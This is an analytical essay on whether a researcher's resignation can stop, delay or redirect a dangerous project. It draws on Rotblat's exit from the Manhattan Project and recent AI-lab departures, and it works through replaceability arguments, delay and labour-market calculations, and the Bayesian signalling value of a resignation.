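# Whether a researcher's withdrawal can change the course of a dangerous project

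## What it would mean for a departure to change a project

A researcher who comes to think a project is dangerous can leave or stay and argue against it. Physicists faced that choice over nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and researchers face it now at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote that he worked on the wartime atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. He wrote that he asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, late in 1944, when it became evident that the Germans had given up on building one. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and his former colleagues tested a bomb less than seven months later.

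Whether his departure changed the project is a causal question, separate from the moral question of whether he was right to leave. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a change.

### Five outcomes

When people disagree about whether a resignation "worked", they often have different results in mind. At least five are worth separating:

- Stopping the project. The work ends, and its sponsor does not restart it with other people.
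- Delaying it. The same result arrives, but later.
- Redirecting the research. The group carries on and builds something else, or drops one line of work, or adds safeguards it would have skipped.
- Changing how the result is used. The thing exists, but its owners use it less, or later, or under conditions.
- Changing the rules for later projects. Laws, contracts, professional codes or plain expectations are different for the next people who face the choice.

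Any of these can happen without the others. A departure can also make the project more dangerous. If the person who left was the one arguing for safeguards, the group may work faster and with fewer of them.

A project stops when the people who fund and direct it decide to stop it. A researcher who leaves withdraws one person's labour, which gives those people a new practical reason to stop only if the work was on the critical path (the sequence of tasks whose delay delays the whole project) and nobody else could take it over. Legislators, employers, professional bodies and students deciding where to work set the rules for later projects. They may hear of the departure years afterwards, and they have no reason to care how quickly the researcher was replaced. A departure can therefore fail completely to stop a project and still influence later ones.

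Rotblat is the usual example. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* describes his later work with the Pugwash Conferences, meetings on weapons of mass destruction that he helped to organise from 1957. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. It is less clear that he had to leave the project to do this work. Rotblat wrote that he met old colleagues from the bomb project at Pugwash, and if Holdren is right, none of them had left on moral grounds.

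### Exit, voice and counterfactual effect

Exit means leaving a project, or refusing to join it, because one objects to it. A researcher who leaves for a better salary takes away just as much labour, but that is not exit in this sense. Voice means objecting while staying, by memo, petition, vote or open letter. Both terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on how people respond to decline in firms and states.

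A researcher can argue against a project from inside and then leave. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a campaign inside Google against an AI deal with the Pentagon, in which he lobbied senior managers and tried to make signing harder internally. Google signed, and Turner left. In a case like that, any effect of leaving is in addition to whatever the arguing had already done.

The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act. The idea is standard in philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces its best-known form to David Lewis, for whom a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". One event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. Lewis also gave a looser version that allows for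 chance, in which the later event need only have been much less likely without the earlier one. Judging a departure usually requires the looser version. Suppose a resignation raises the odds of a safety law from 10% to 30%, and the law passes. We can't know that the law would have failed otherwise, but under the looser version the resignation still counts as one of its causes.

Lewis's method for working out what would have happened is roughly to hold the past fixed up to the moment of the act, change only the act, and follow events from there. Suppose an accident at a laboratory leads an engineer to resign and also leads the managers to write a new safety rule. The accident came before the resignation, so it still happens in the comparison where the engineer stays, and the managers still write the rule. The resignation therefore contributed nothing to the rule. It is an easy mistake to reason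 that without the resignation there would have been no accident, and so no rule.

A resignation can cause a change that would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, so the other does not fire. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died without her. Now suppose that two senior scientists are each ready to resign over a contract, and the company cancels it as soon as one of them does. That resignation caused the cancellation but had almost no counterfactual effect, because the colleague would have resigned the next day. Similarly, a researcher's departure has little counterfactual effect on the work itself when a capable replacement is ready to take the job.

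"Without the act" is also ambiguous when the act is a departure. A researcher who does not leave might stay and keep quiet or stay and object every week. Leaving may affect the project more than keeping quiet would but less than objecting persistently would, so anyone who claims that a departure mattered should specify which alternative they are comparing it with.

A case from the autumn of 2026 shows how easy it is to overestimate or underestimate what a departure changes. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had resigned over the company's military contracts. She had signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade her to criticise her employer even after she left, but she spoke to the press anyway. According to Radar Digital's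 *Google DeepMind* (2026), British colleagues then checked their own contracts, found similar clauses and began pressing for their removal, and Google confirmed that it had removed the lifelong term from its contracts for new staff.

Judged by the contracts she objected to, her departure apparently had no effect. One of them was unlikely to end because of her. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that a $1.2 billion cloud-computing deal, which Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, forbade either company to shut the service down. But this test considers only whether the project stopped. It leaves out the employment terms and whether the work slowed.

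Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google's change of course on gagging former staff. She may well have done so, but the order of events does not prove it. Radar Digital reports that Google said only that it had changed its hiring contracts "recently", which could mean before she resigned. The change also had other possible causes. A second DeepMind researcher resigned over military work in the same month, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The *Washington Post* was investigating, and it was doubtful whether Google could have enforced the clause. The most useful evidence would be the date on the first draft of the new contract. If Google's lawyers wrote that draft in August, Liguori's resignation did not cause the change, though it may have sped it up.

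### The Manhattan Project in outline

The American-led Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian support. It ran from 1942 to 1946 under General Leslie Groves of the US Army, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion. More than 90% of the money went on factories and fissile material. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced enriched uranium, and Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium. Los Alamos, where most of the famous physicists worked, designed the weapons on a small share of the budget.

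Groves kept these places apart on purpose. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes a system in which workers knew only what their job required, censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and nobody travelled between sites without Groves's permission. Groves alone knew the whole project, and he set its pace and priorities. Senior scientists at Los Alamos were a partial exception, because the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly talks where they could discuss the work as a whole. The secrecy was far from perfect. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history.

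Secrecy limited what any objector could achieve. A machine operator at Oak Ridge who did not know what the plant was for could not object to its purpose. A physicist who did know could talk to colleagues at the site, but could not write to a newspaper or a member of Congress, and the intelligence chief at Los Alamos ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. When researchers cannot explain why they left, the project loses their labor but nobody else learns of their objections, at least until the secrecy lifts.

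The decision to use the bomb belonged to the president, who was Franklin Roosevelt until his death in April 1945 and Harry Truman after that. Secretary of War Henry Stimson was the chief adviser on the subject. A few scientists had a way to give advice, but none had the authority to decide.

Delay should count as an outcome of its own, because the timing of a project can change its consequences even when the project continues. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, followed on 16 July, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. If the work had gone ten weeks faster, the United States would have had a tested bomb while Germany was still fighting. If it had taken four months longer, the American invasion of Japan planned for November might have begun first, or the war might have ended some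 other way.

### How a frontier AI lab differs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Californian law places duties on a narrower category, the "large frontier developer". According to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the state's frontier AI bill, SB 53, such a developer must have trained models with more than a set amount of computing power and have revenues above $500 million.

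AI companies are private businesses, so the people who can halt a project are executives, boards and investors, though governments can also intervene. Because several companies compete, "project" can mean either one company's programme or the technology itself. A resignation might end work at one company while two others continue the same work, which would stop the project only in the first sense. An AI researcher who resigns can also join a rival within weeks, whereas a scientist who left Los Alamos had no other American bomb project to join.

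AI lab staff can leave without an army's permission, and for the most part they can say why. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026 and immediately warned in public that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and that a senior colleague publicly agreed, which would not have been possible in 1944.

Non-disparagement agreements can limit what departing researchers say, though. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong one when he left OpenAI (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company backed down after press coverage. Older DeepMind contracts still contain a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Google says it does not apply the clause to former staff, but one employee said that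 even an unenforceable clause exists "to basically intimidate people", according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

Staff who stay are less free to speak out than those who leave. OpenAI fired three researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. What they shared is not public. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock says California law generally protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. SB 53 extended the protection to reports of catastrophic risk as well as breaches of law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But according to Greenberg Traurig's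 *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and has no such duty would not be covered.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Nobody has run an experiment that randomly removes a conscientious researcher from some dangerous projects and not from others. The available evidence is of several kinds, and each has different weaknesses.

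In theory, a departure should matter under certain conditions, such as when the leaver is hard to replace, but theory cannot show how often those conditions hold.

Statistical studies come closest to measuring what would have happened if someone had stayed, provided that the state of the project did not cause the departure. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) used the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists, comparing their co-authors with similar scientists who had not lost a collaborator. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. Because the co-authors' publication records did not cause the deaths, the drop is hard to explain except by the loss. But these were academics in medical research, and the study measures the effect of losing a colleague's ideas and labour, not the effect of a resignation as a protest. Even good studies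 of this type leave some doubt about cause, as *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* acknowledges.

Histories of people who left or refused weapons work give good evidence of their motives and of what happened next. They give weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because no one can observe how the Manhattan Project would have gone had Rotblat stayed. Some also rely on memoirs that the leavers wrote decades later.

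Dissenters inside the wartime project left memos and petitions with dates and addressees. These documents can establish whether an argument reached the person with the power to act, and therefore whether it could have persuaded them. If it arrived and nothing changed, the documents alone rarely show whether that person considered it.

The effects of organised refusals are easier to trace, because managers faced with hundreds of signatures usually have to answer in public. But employees tend to object in large numbers when journalists and politicians are objecting too, so it is hard to tell how much each group contributed to any change.

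Resignations from AI labs are recent and well reported, and many of the researchers who left have explained their reasons at length, but the companies' deliberations mostly remain private. Researchers who left over the same worries and said nothing are missing from the record, so the known cases lean towards people who wanted to be heard. It is also too early to look for changed rules after the most recent departures, since the first Pugwash conference met more than twelve years after Rotblat left the Manhattan Project.

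## Theory of what a departure takes away: the replaceability argument

When a researcher leaves a project, the project loses that person's work. Managers then usually hire someone else, which is why people with doubts about their jobs so often say that if they didn't do it, somebody else would. Philosophers and career advisers call this the replaceability argument. For a researcher deciding whether to leave a dangerous project, it goes roughly like this:

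1. If she leaves, the project will hire someone else to do her work.
2. The new person will do it about as well and about as soon.
3. So the project will reach the same result at about the same time, whether she leaves or stays.
4. Her only reason to leave would be a difference to that result.
5. So she has no reason to leave.

The first three lines are a prediction about a workplace and a labour market, which could be true of one researcher and false of a colleague. The fourth line is a moral claim. Much of the philosophical debate takes the prediction for granted and is about the moral claim, so drawing conclusions from it about the effects of departures requires some care.

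### George the chemist

Philosophers usually start from Bernard Williams's case of George, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist says he can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and the post will then go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist wants George to take the job partly because this other man alarms him.

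On these facts, a refusal speeds up the weapons research. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, which seems to mean that George should take the post. Williams thought this answer was wrong, but that utilitarians would have to find it obvious.

He did not question the older chemist's prediction, because he had written it into the story. He conceded that examples like this can arbitrarily cut off the characters' alternatives. A real George would not know for certain who else wanted the job, or whether the older chemist, still worried about the zealot, would find a second reluctant candidate. The example is useful for asking what George should do if replacement is certain, but it is not evidence that replacement is common.

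### The integrity objection and MacAskill's reply

Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He accepted that the zealous chemist's extra work would result from George's refusal, but denied that George would be making it happen, since the other man has plans and intentions of his own. Williams argued that a theory requiring George to set aside a conviction on which he has built his life, because of a stranger's plans, attacks his integrity by cutting him off from the source of his own actions.

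Williams accepted that George's refusal would have a bad counterfactual effect, but argued that this does not settle what George should do. He also did not think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveller agrees to shoot one of them himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian answer, to shoot the one, was probably right. Someone who believes that a project could kill very large numbers of people may reasonably wonder which of the two cases is closer to their own.

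The philosopher Jonathan Glover was less sympathetic. He discussed a scientist much like George in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", also published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He named the refusal to take part the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person takes no part in lies even if lies rule the world. Glover admired people who live this way, but thought they can make the wrong decision, because keeping their own hands clean may harm others.

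William MacAskill (2013) needed an answer to Williams because *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* defends taking a well-paid job, sometimes even a morally controversial one, in order to give away much of the salary. He granted that Williams was right about George but argued that many people are not in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the industry, and many young people are still working out their commitments. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for a petrochemical company because people who work there usually make climate change worse. MacAskill argued that if she would pollute no more than whoever would otherwise take the job, and would give her salary to climate projects, the job serves what she cares about and integrity requires her to revise her dislike of it. His historical example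 was Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to pay for Karl Marx's research.

The argument about mistakes may also apply to George, depending on what he is committed to, although MacAskill let that case stand. If George wants the world to contain fewer chemical weapons, taking the post and working without zeal serves his commitment quite well. If he is committed to not making them himself, he has made no mistake in refusing, and the other candidate gives him no reason to change his mind. Rotblat and the AI researchers who have resigned may have held either commitment, or both. Whether leaving changes the course of a project matters much more to someone with the first commitment.

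MacAskill also considered people who take such a job and then burn out or gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He treated these as practical risks that a person could test and manage. They are more serious for a researcher who stays on a dangerous project to restrain it. If she burns out after a year, the project has a vacancy anyway, and if she comes to share her colleagues' priorities, she no longer differs from the person who would have replaced her.

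### Chains of replacement

The simplest way to estimate a worker's contribution is to compare her with whoever would otherwise have the job. MacAskill gave the example of Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, having Sophie in the job saves one more life a week.

But the replacement would usually have been doing other work. Benjamin Todd, who helped to start the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made this objection in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He called the comparison with a single replacement the Simple Analysis. In reality there is a chain of replacements, which he called the Iteration Effect, and a proper estimate has to add up what changes at every step.

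Suppose a physicist leaves a weapons laboratory, which then hires an engineer from a battery company. The battery company replaces the engineer with a university lecturer, whom the university can't afford to replace. The weapons laboratory has lost a few months of one person's work, while most of the lasting loss falls on the university's students. The net effect of the departure also depends on what the physicist does next.

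Most of the chain of replacements does not affect the fate of a single project, but it matters when the replacement comes from a rival. If one frontier AI lab fills a vacancy by hiring from another, the first lab keeps its pace and the second slows down a little. A researcher who left because she was worried about the first lab in particular has achieved almost nothing. If she was worried about the technology as a whole, she has removed one worker from it, provided that the second lab does not hire someone new to the field. If she then takes a job at the second lab herself, the technology has lost only her work during the weeks between jobs.

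Todd concluded that such consequences of taking a job usually determine which career is ethically better, even after accounting for moral constraints and the harmful signals a choice might send.

### How long a departure delays the work

A project with 200 equally productive researchers has 24 months of work left, or 4,800 person-months. One researcher leaves. Her post stays empty for 4 months, and her successor then works at 90% of her rate for the other 20.

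The project loses 4 person-months while the post is vacant and another 2, a tenth of 20, because the successor works more slowly. The whole staff does about 200 person-months of work each month, so making up the 6 lost takes 6/200 of a month, or 0.03 months, which is about a day.

In general, if a team of N people has T months of work left, the post stays empty for v months, and the successor works at a fraction q of the leaver's rate, then

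delay ≈ [v + (1 − q)(T − v)] / N months.

If nobody replaces the leaver, the project loses all 24 of her remaining months of work, but the formula still gives a delay of less than four days. Replacement recovers three-quarters of the lost work in this example, but the delay would be short either way because one researcher does only one two-hundredth of the work. On a team of five, the same departure, with the same vacancy and the same successor, would delay the project by more than a month.

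The usual form of the argument puts too much emphasis on whether anyone else could fill a researcher's post, at least for big projects. Even if nobody could, her leaving might not delay the project much.

The calculation assumes that any researcher can pick up any part of the work. But if the person who leaves was doing a task on the critical path, and no one takes it over until a successor arrives, everything that depends on the task is delayed too. A 4-month vacancy then delays the project by 4 months, which is more than a hundred times the delay in the first example. The delay is longer still if the successor is slower at the task.

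Few real tasks are entirely of one kind or the other. Managers who see that a crucial task has stopped will move someone onto it, even if that person does it badly at first, and they may reorder the work so that less depends on it. A task with five months to spare can sit untouched for four without delaying the project. The effect of a departure therefore depends more on what the project is waiting for than on how eminent the researcher is. While the Manhattan Project was waiting for uranium or plutonium, a designer's absence from Los Alamos would have delayed it only if it set the design back so far that the material was ready first.

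### What the labour market does

The delay calculation assumes that a successor will turn up. Economics offers a way to estimate how likely that is in a market with many employers and many workers of similar skill. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan described the method in 2014 in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* He asked how many extra jobs are created when one person joins a field, and the same calculation can be applied in reverse when someone withdraws.

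Two numbers determine the answer. The elasticity of demand, Ed, is the percentage change in the number of people employers hire when wages rise by 1%. It is negative because employers hire fewer people when wages rise, so the calculation uses its absolute value, |Ed|. The elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage change in the number of people willing to do the work when wages rise by 1%.

When one worker withdraws, employers are one person short at the old wage. They bid the wage up, and the higher wage closes the gap from both sides. Some people who would not have taken the job before now take it, and some employers decide to do without. Together the two responses have to add up to one worker. For each 1% rise in the wage, the first response is worth Es and the second |Ed|, so the part of the gap that employers close by cutting posts is

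|Ed| / (Es + |Ed|).

That fraction is the fall in employment when one worker withdraws. In a field of 1,000 people where |Ed| is 0.5 and Es is 1.5, one withdrawal leaves a gap of 0.1%. A 1% wage rise would close a gap of 2%, because it would draw in 1.5% more workers and lead employers to cut 0.5% of posts, so a rise of 0.05% closes this one. That rise draws in three-quarters of a worker (0.075%) and leads employers to cut the remaining quarter of a post (0.025%), so employment falls by a quarter of a worker.

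The figure is an average, and it is easiest to read as a one-in-four chance that a post disappears. A single withdrawal will usually be too small for any employer to notice. But O'Keeffe-O'Donovan pointed out that if 1,000 withdrawals would have an effect, one has on average a thousandth of it, because any of them could be the one that makes an employer reconsider.

The result lies between zero and one, depending on the field. If the rules fix the number of posts below the number of qualified applicants, as with training places for British doctors, someone else takes the post and employment does not fall. If workers can easily move in from other fields, as in banking or consultancy, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected the effect to be below a half. If no additional person can do the work at any wage, Es is zero and employment falls by one whole worker. He thought the model broke down for very specialised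 jobs, where employers can't find the people they want.

Ben Kuhn wrote in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that such shortages were common. He gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that in his account hired every qualified person it could find. A firm like that has no queue of acceptable candidates, so each person who turns it down leaves it with one fewer worker. A reader replied that the firm would probably lower its standard for "qualified" if good people became scarcer, and so recover part of the loss later. Todd also replied, giving a range of 0.2 to 0.8 jobs for each worker added, which he said was too much to treat as negligible.

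Frontier AI research looks more like Kuhn's case than like medical training, but any number for its elasticities would be a guess. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan found few usable estimates for any single industry. Elasticities also change with time. The supply of people with a rare skill is nearly fixed in the first few months after a departure, but becomes much more elastic over several years as high pay attracts students into the field. The effect of a departure therefore depends on whether the project finishes before those students graduate.

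The formula also describes the whole market, and a dangerous project is only one employer in it. When wages rise, the employers least able to afford the new wage give up posts. A rich company can outbid a university for the next candidate. The company's staff then stays the same size, and the loss of a quarter of a worker falls on the university.

### When the replacement falls short

A scarce skill makes a vacancy last longer. Scarcity alone adds little delay in a large team of interchangeable people. If the search in the 200-person example takes a year, the delay grows from one day to two. Scarcity has a large effect when the person is also on the critical path, because each month of searching then delays the project by a month.

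Tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down, has a similar effect. A researcher may be the only one who remembers which of last year's failed experiments were real failures and which came from a faulty instrument. Even a better-qualified successor will have to repeat some of them. Colleagues who relied on the person who left may also slow down, as the co-authors of the life scientists who died suddenly seem to have done.

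When many researchers leave at once, the loss grows faster than the number of leavers. Suppose 20 of the 200 researchers leave together. If the project finds 20 successors on the same terms as before, the delay is about 18 days. If only five suitable people are available, the other 15 posts stay empty for the full 24 months, the project loses 390 person-months, and it finishes about two months late. That is about 70 times the delay from a single departure, with only 20 times as many leavers. Tacit knowledge makes this worse, since a successor can usually learn it from the leaver's colleagues, but not if they have left too.

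In all these cases the project loses more than the replaceability argument predicts, which gives someone who wants to slow it down a reason to leave. But if the successor would be less careful, that is a reason to stay. Suppose the researcher in the 200-person project spends four days a week building the system and one day testing whether it is safe, and her successor is just as skilled but builds all five days. The project loses 3.2 person-months of building while the position is vacant. Over the next 20 months, the successor adds 4 person-months of building in time the researcher would have spent on tests. The project finishes a few hours earlier than if she had stayed, with 4.8 fewer person-months of safety testing.

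When a researcher leaves over an objection, the candidates for her job will probably be less worried than she was, because people who share her objection are unlikely to apply, particularly if she has made her reasons public. If she has a skill in building the system that nobody else has, her leaving slows the project. But if her rare skill is in finding the system's faults, the project loses something it needed in order to be safe, so the scarcity of her skill is a reason to stay.

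The case for staying assumes that the researcher's caution makes a difference while she is there. MacAskill cited Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler was in charge and could decide how badly the factories worked. A junior researcher whose managers ignore her test results does not restrain the project. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job and does just enough to avoid dismissal, and he doubted that many people could keep this up. Someone who deceives her colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere, and may come to despise herself. Another problem is that almost anyone can believe that their replacement would be worse.

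### Where people overuse the argument

80,000 Hours did a good deal to popularise the replaceability argument, and later apologised for how it had presented it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd wrote that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. The sound version of the argument establishes only that the true impact is smaller than it looks, and half of a great deal of harm is still a great deal. Employers may fail to fill the post at the salary on offer, and their first choice may be much better than their second. As a simple test, he suggested asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

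Scientists sometimes extend the argument by saying that someone will make a given discovery eventually. David Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, called this the "eventual" fallacy, because over a long enough period it would justify any research. In one of his examples, a physicist has thought of a way to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb. Others are bound to find it too, but perhaps not for at least five years, so keeping quiet could delay the weapon by that long even though replacement is certain.

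Koepsell proposed that such research is justified only if L + P is greater than R, where R is the risk of the work, L is the likelihood that someone else will independently discover and use the same thing, and P is the protective benefit of investigating it now. He scored research on smallpox, which vaccination had already eradicated in nature, at 90 for risk, 70 for likelihood and 10 for benefit, so it fails by 10 points. Ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches, scores 100, 99 and 0. It fails by only one point, and Koepsell remarked that the 99 approaches 100 as time passes. A rule under which research that could end life on Earth nearly qualifies gives too much weight to what other people might do. The rule also adds a probability to a benefit, which is hard to make sense of. Koepsell's more persuasive point is that scientists share responsibility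 for foreseeable catastrophes, and should sometimes hold back from publishing or investigating.

The philosopher John Forge reached a stricter conclusion about weapons without discussing replacement. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), he argued that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to do harm unless the harm is justified. A weapons researcher cannot know that it will be, he argued, because she produces a design, which remains available after the war that justified it. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union, and sixty years later he was distressed to see people use it to kill civilians. Forge concluded that scientists should never do weapons research in peacetime, and otherwise only when an aggressor immediately threatens their country.

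On Forge's principle, a willing replacement is no excuse. His point about designs also affects the estimate of what a refusal changes. A refusal delays the design by a month if the successor would produce it a month later, but if she would never have thought of it, the refusal prevents any use of it until someone else invents it.

People also confuse "someone else will do it" with "my part is too small to matter", which Glover treated as a separate excuse. To answer it, he imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person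 is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if the fraction is too small to notice. The same reasoning applies to delay. If 100 of the 200 researchers leave, and the project replaces them all on the terms of the first example, it finishes about three months late. Each departure adds about a day to that delay, and those days can't each count as nothing if the three months matter.

Glover contrasted this with cases that have a sharp cut-off, like an election, where one more vote changes nothing unless it decides the result. A day's delay can work the same way if what matters is whether the project finishes before a treaty takes effect or a war ends. If the deadline is equally likely to fall on any day of a particular year, and the project would otherwise finish during that year, a delay of one day has a 1 in 365 chance of making the project miss the deadline. Someone who thinks the project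 could cause a catastrophe may not consider even that small chance negligible.

The story about the beans does not answer the replaceability argument. If another bandit would take every bean that a reluctant one left, no victim would have more to eat. Glover also rejected the familiar reply "what if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a fair description of what the weapons scientist does has to include the equally qualified person who will take the job if she refuses. With that person included, asking what would happen if everyone in her position accepted gives the same answer as asking what happens if she does.

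Glover thought the better reply was to consider the other effects of a refusal. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. If she refuses on principle, her colleagues may also come to think a little less of weapons work, an influence that a candidate who merely failed to get the job does not have. Glover admitted that the consequences might still favour taking the job for a scientist with a large family, no other prospects and no standing among her colleagues. He wrote that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have mattered enormously, but that most people attract far less interest.

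## Theory of what a departure adds and what it costs: signal, information, precedent and lost influence

Even if a successor takes over a researcher's work, her departure may change how some of the people who saw her leave think about the project. Her fame matters, as Glover thought, but an outsider interpreting her resignation also needs to know what she gave up, how many other people could have resigned, and whether anyone can check what she says. The project also loses an internal critic when she leaves.

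### Why a sacrifice makes a warning more believable

Anyone can easily say that a project is dangerous, including someone who wants attention or has a grudge against a manager. A costly signal is an act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would have to give up too much to do it. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), about workers who know how productive they are and employers who don't. *Signaling to Experts* describes the standard version, in which education is pure waste but is a greater burden for less productive workers, so employers can infer something about a worker's productivity from a degree even if the worker learned nothing useful.

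For a costly signal to be informative, its net benefit has to differ between types of sender, according to Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter. With resignations, everyone may lose the same amount of money but get different benefits in return. Suppose that anyone who resigns from a laboratory gives up $2 million in shares. A researcher who thinks the project could kill a great many people would pay $3 million to stop taking part in it. A researcher who merely dislikes his manager would get satisfaction and publicity worth $500,000 to him. Only the first would resign. If the shares were worth $100,000, both would resign, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. If the shares were worth $5 million, both would stay.

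The strength of a departure as a signal depends on how much the researcher loses after counting pay from the next job. A researcher whose new employer replaces her lost shares has made no financial sacrifice, however large the reported sum. Kokotajlo kept his OpenAI equity in the end, but an outsider should count the full sum he risked by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

All this is evidence that the person is sincere. Sincere people can still be wrong about a project, so an outsider has to ask how often someone like this would resign from a safe one.

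### How far one resignation should move an outsider

Suppose an outsider puts the chance that a project is gravely dangerous at 20%. She has been watching one particular insider, the head of testing. She thinks he would quit with probability 5% if the project is gravely dangerous and 1% if it is not. He quits. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her new estimate is

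(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.010 / 0.018 ≈ 56%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such projects, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The head of testing quits in 10 of the dangerous projects and 8 of the safe ones, so 10 of the 18 resignations come from dangerous projects.

How much people give up by quitting affects those two probabilities. If they gave up little, some would resign for the publicity whatever the state of the project. If this added 4 percentage points in both cases, the head of testing would quit with probability 9% or 5%. The same resignation would then raise her estimate to only 31%.

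If he stays, her estimate falls only from 20% to about 19%, because he would probably have stayed in either case. Companies sometimes point to respected people who have not left, but one such person staying is very weak evidence of safety.

Now suppose that she was watching nobody in particular. The laboratory employs 1,000 people, and each of them quits in protest with probability 0.5% if the project is gravely dangerous and 0.1% if it is not. Each employee is still five times as likely to quit a dangerous project, as before. But the chance that at least one person quits is

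1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99% if it is dangerous, and 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63% if it is not.

She was likely to read about a resignation either way. When she does, her estimate rises from 20% to about 28%.

If she looks up the researcher only after he resigns, the right estimate may be 28% rather than the 56% from the first calculation, because she would have done the same for any of the other 999. A senior person's resignation is more informative, partly because the group is smaller. If only ten people have a full view of the project, and each would quit with probability 5% or 1%, then learning that one of them has quit raises her estimate to 51%, nearly as much as when she had singled him out beforehand. Senior people also tend to have seen more of the evidence, which should widen the gap between the two probabilities.

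A full count is much more useful than the news that somebody left. On the same assumptions, the laboratory of 1,000 should produce about five protest resignations if it is gravely dangerous and about one if it is not. If she knows that exactly five people quit, her estimate of the probability that it is gravely dangerous goes to 94%, and with three it is 36%. With exactly one, it falls to about 2%, because a dangerous project would almost certainly have lost more. She rarely has such a count, because some people leave quietly.

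These figures also assume that people decide separately. If two named insiders quit independently, each with the original 5% and 1%, the estimate rises to 86%. But if the second was always going to follow the first, the second resignation adds no information and the estimate stays at 56%. An outsider should therefore worry more when five people from different groups leave and cite different evidence than when five members of one team decide together to leave.

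### What the leaver knows, what she may say and what others can check

A resignation can also release information. This could be its most valuable effect, since outsiders who learn the facts no longer have to guess them from someone's career decisions. But a resignation often releases much less information than people expect.

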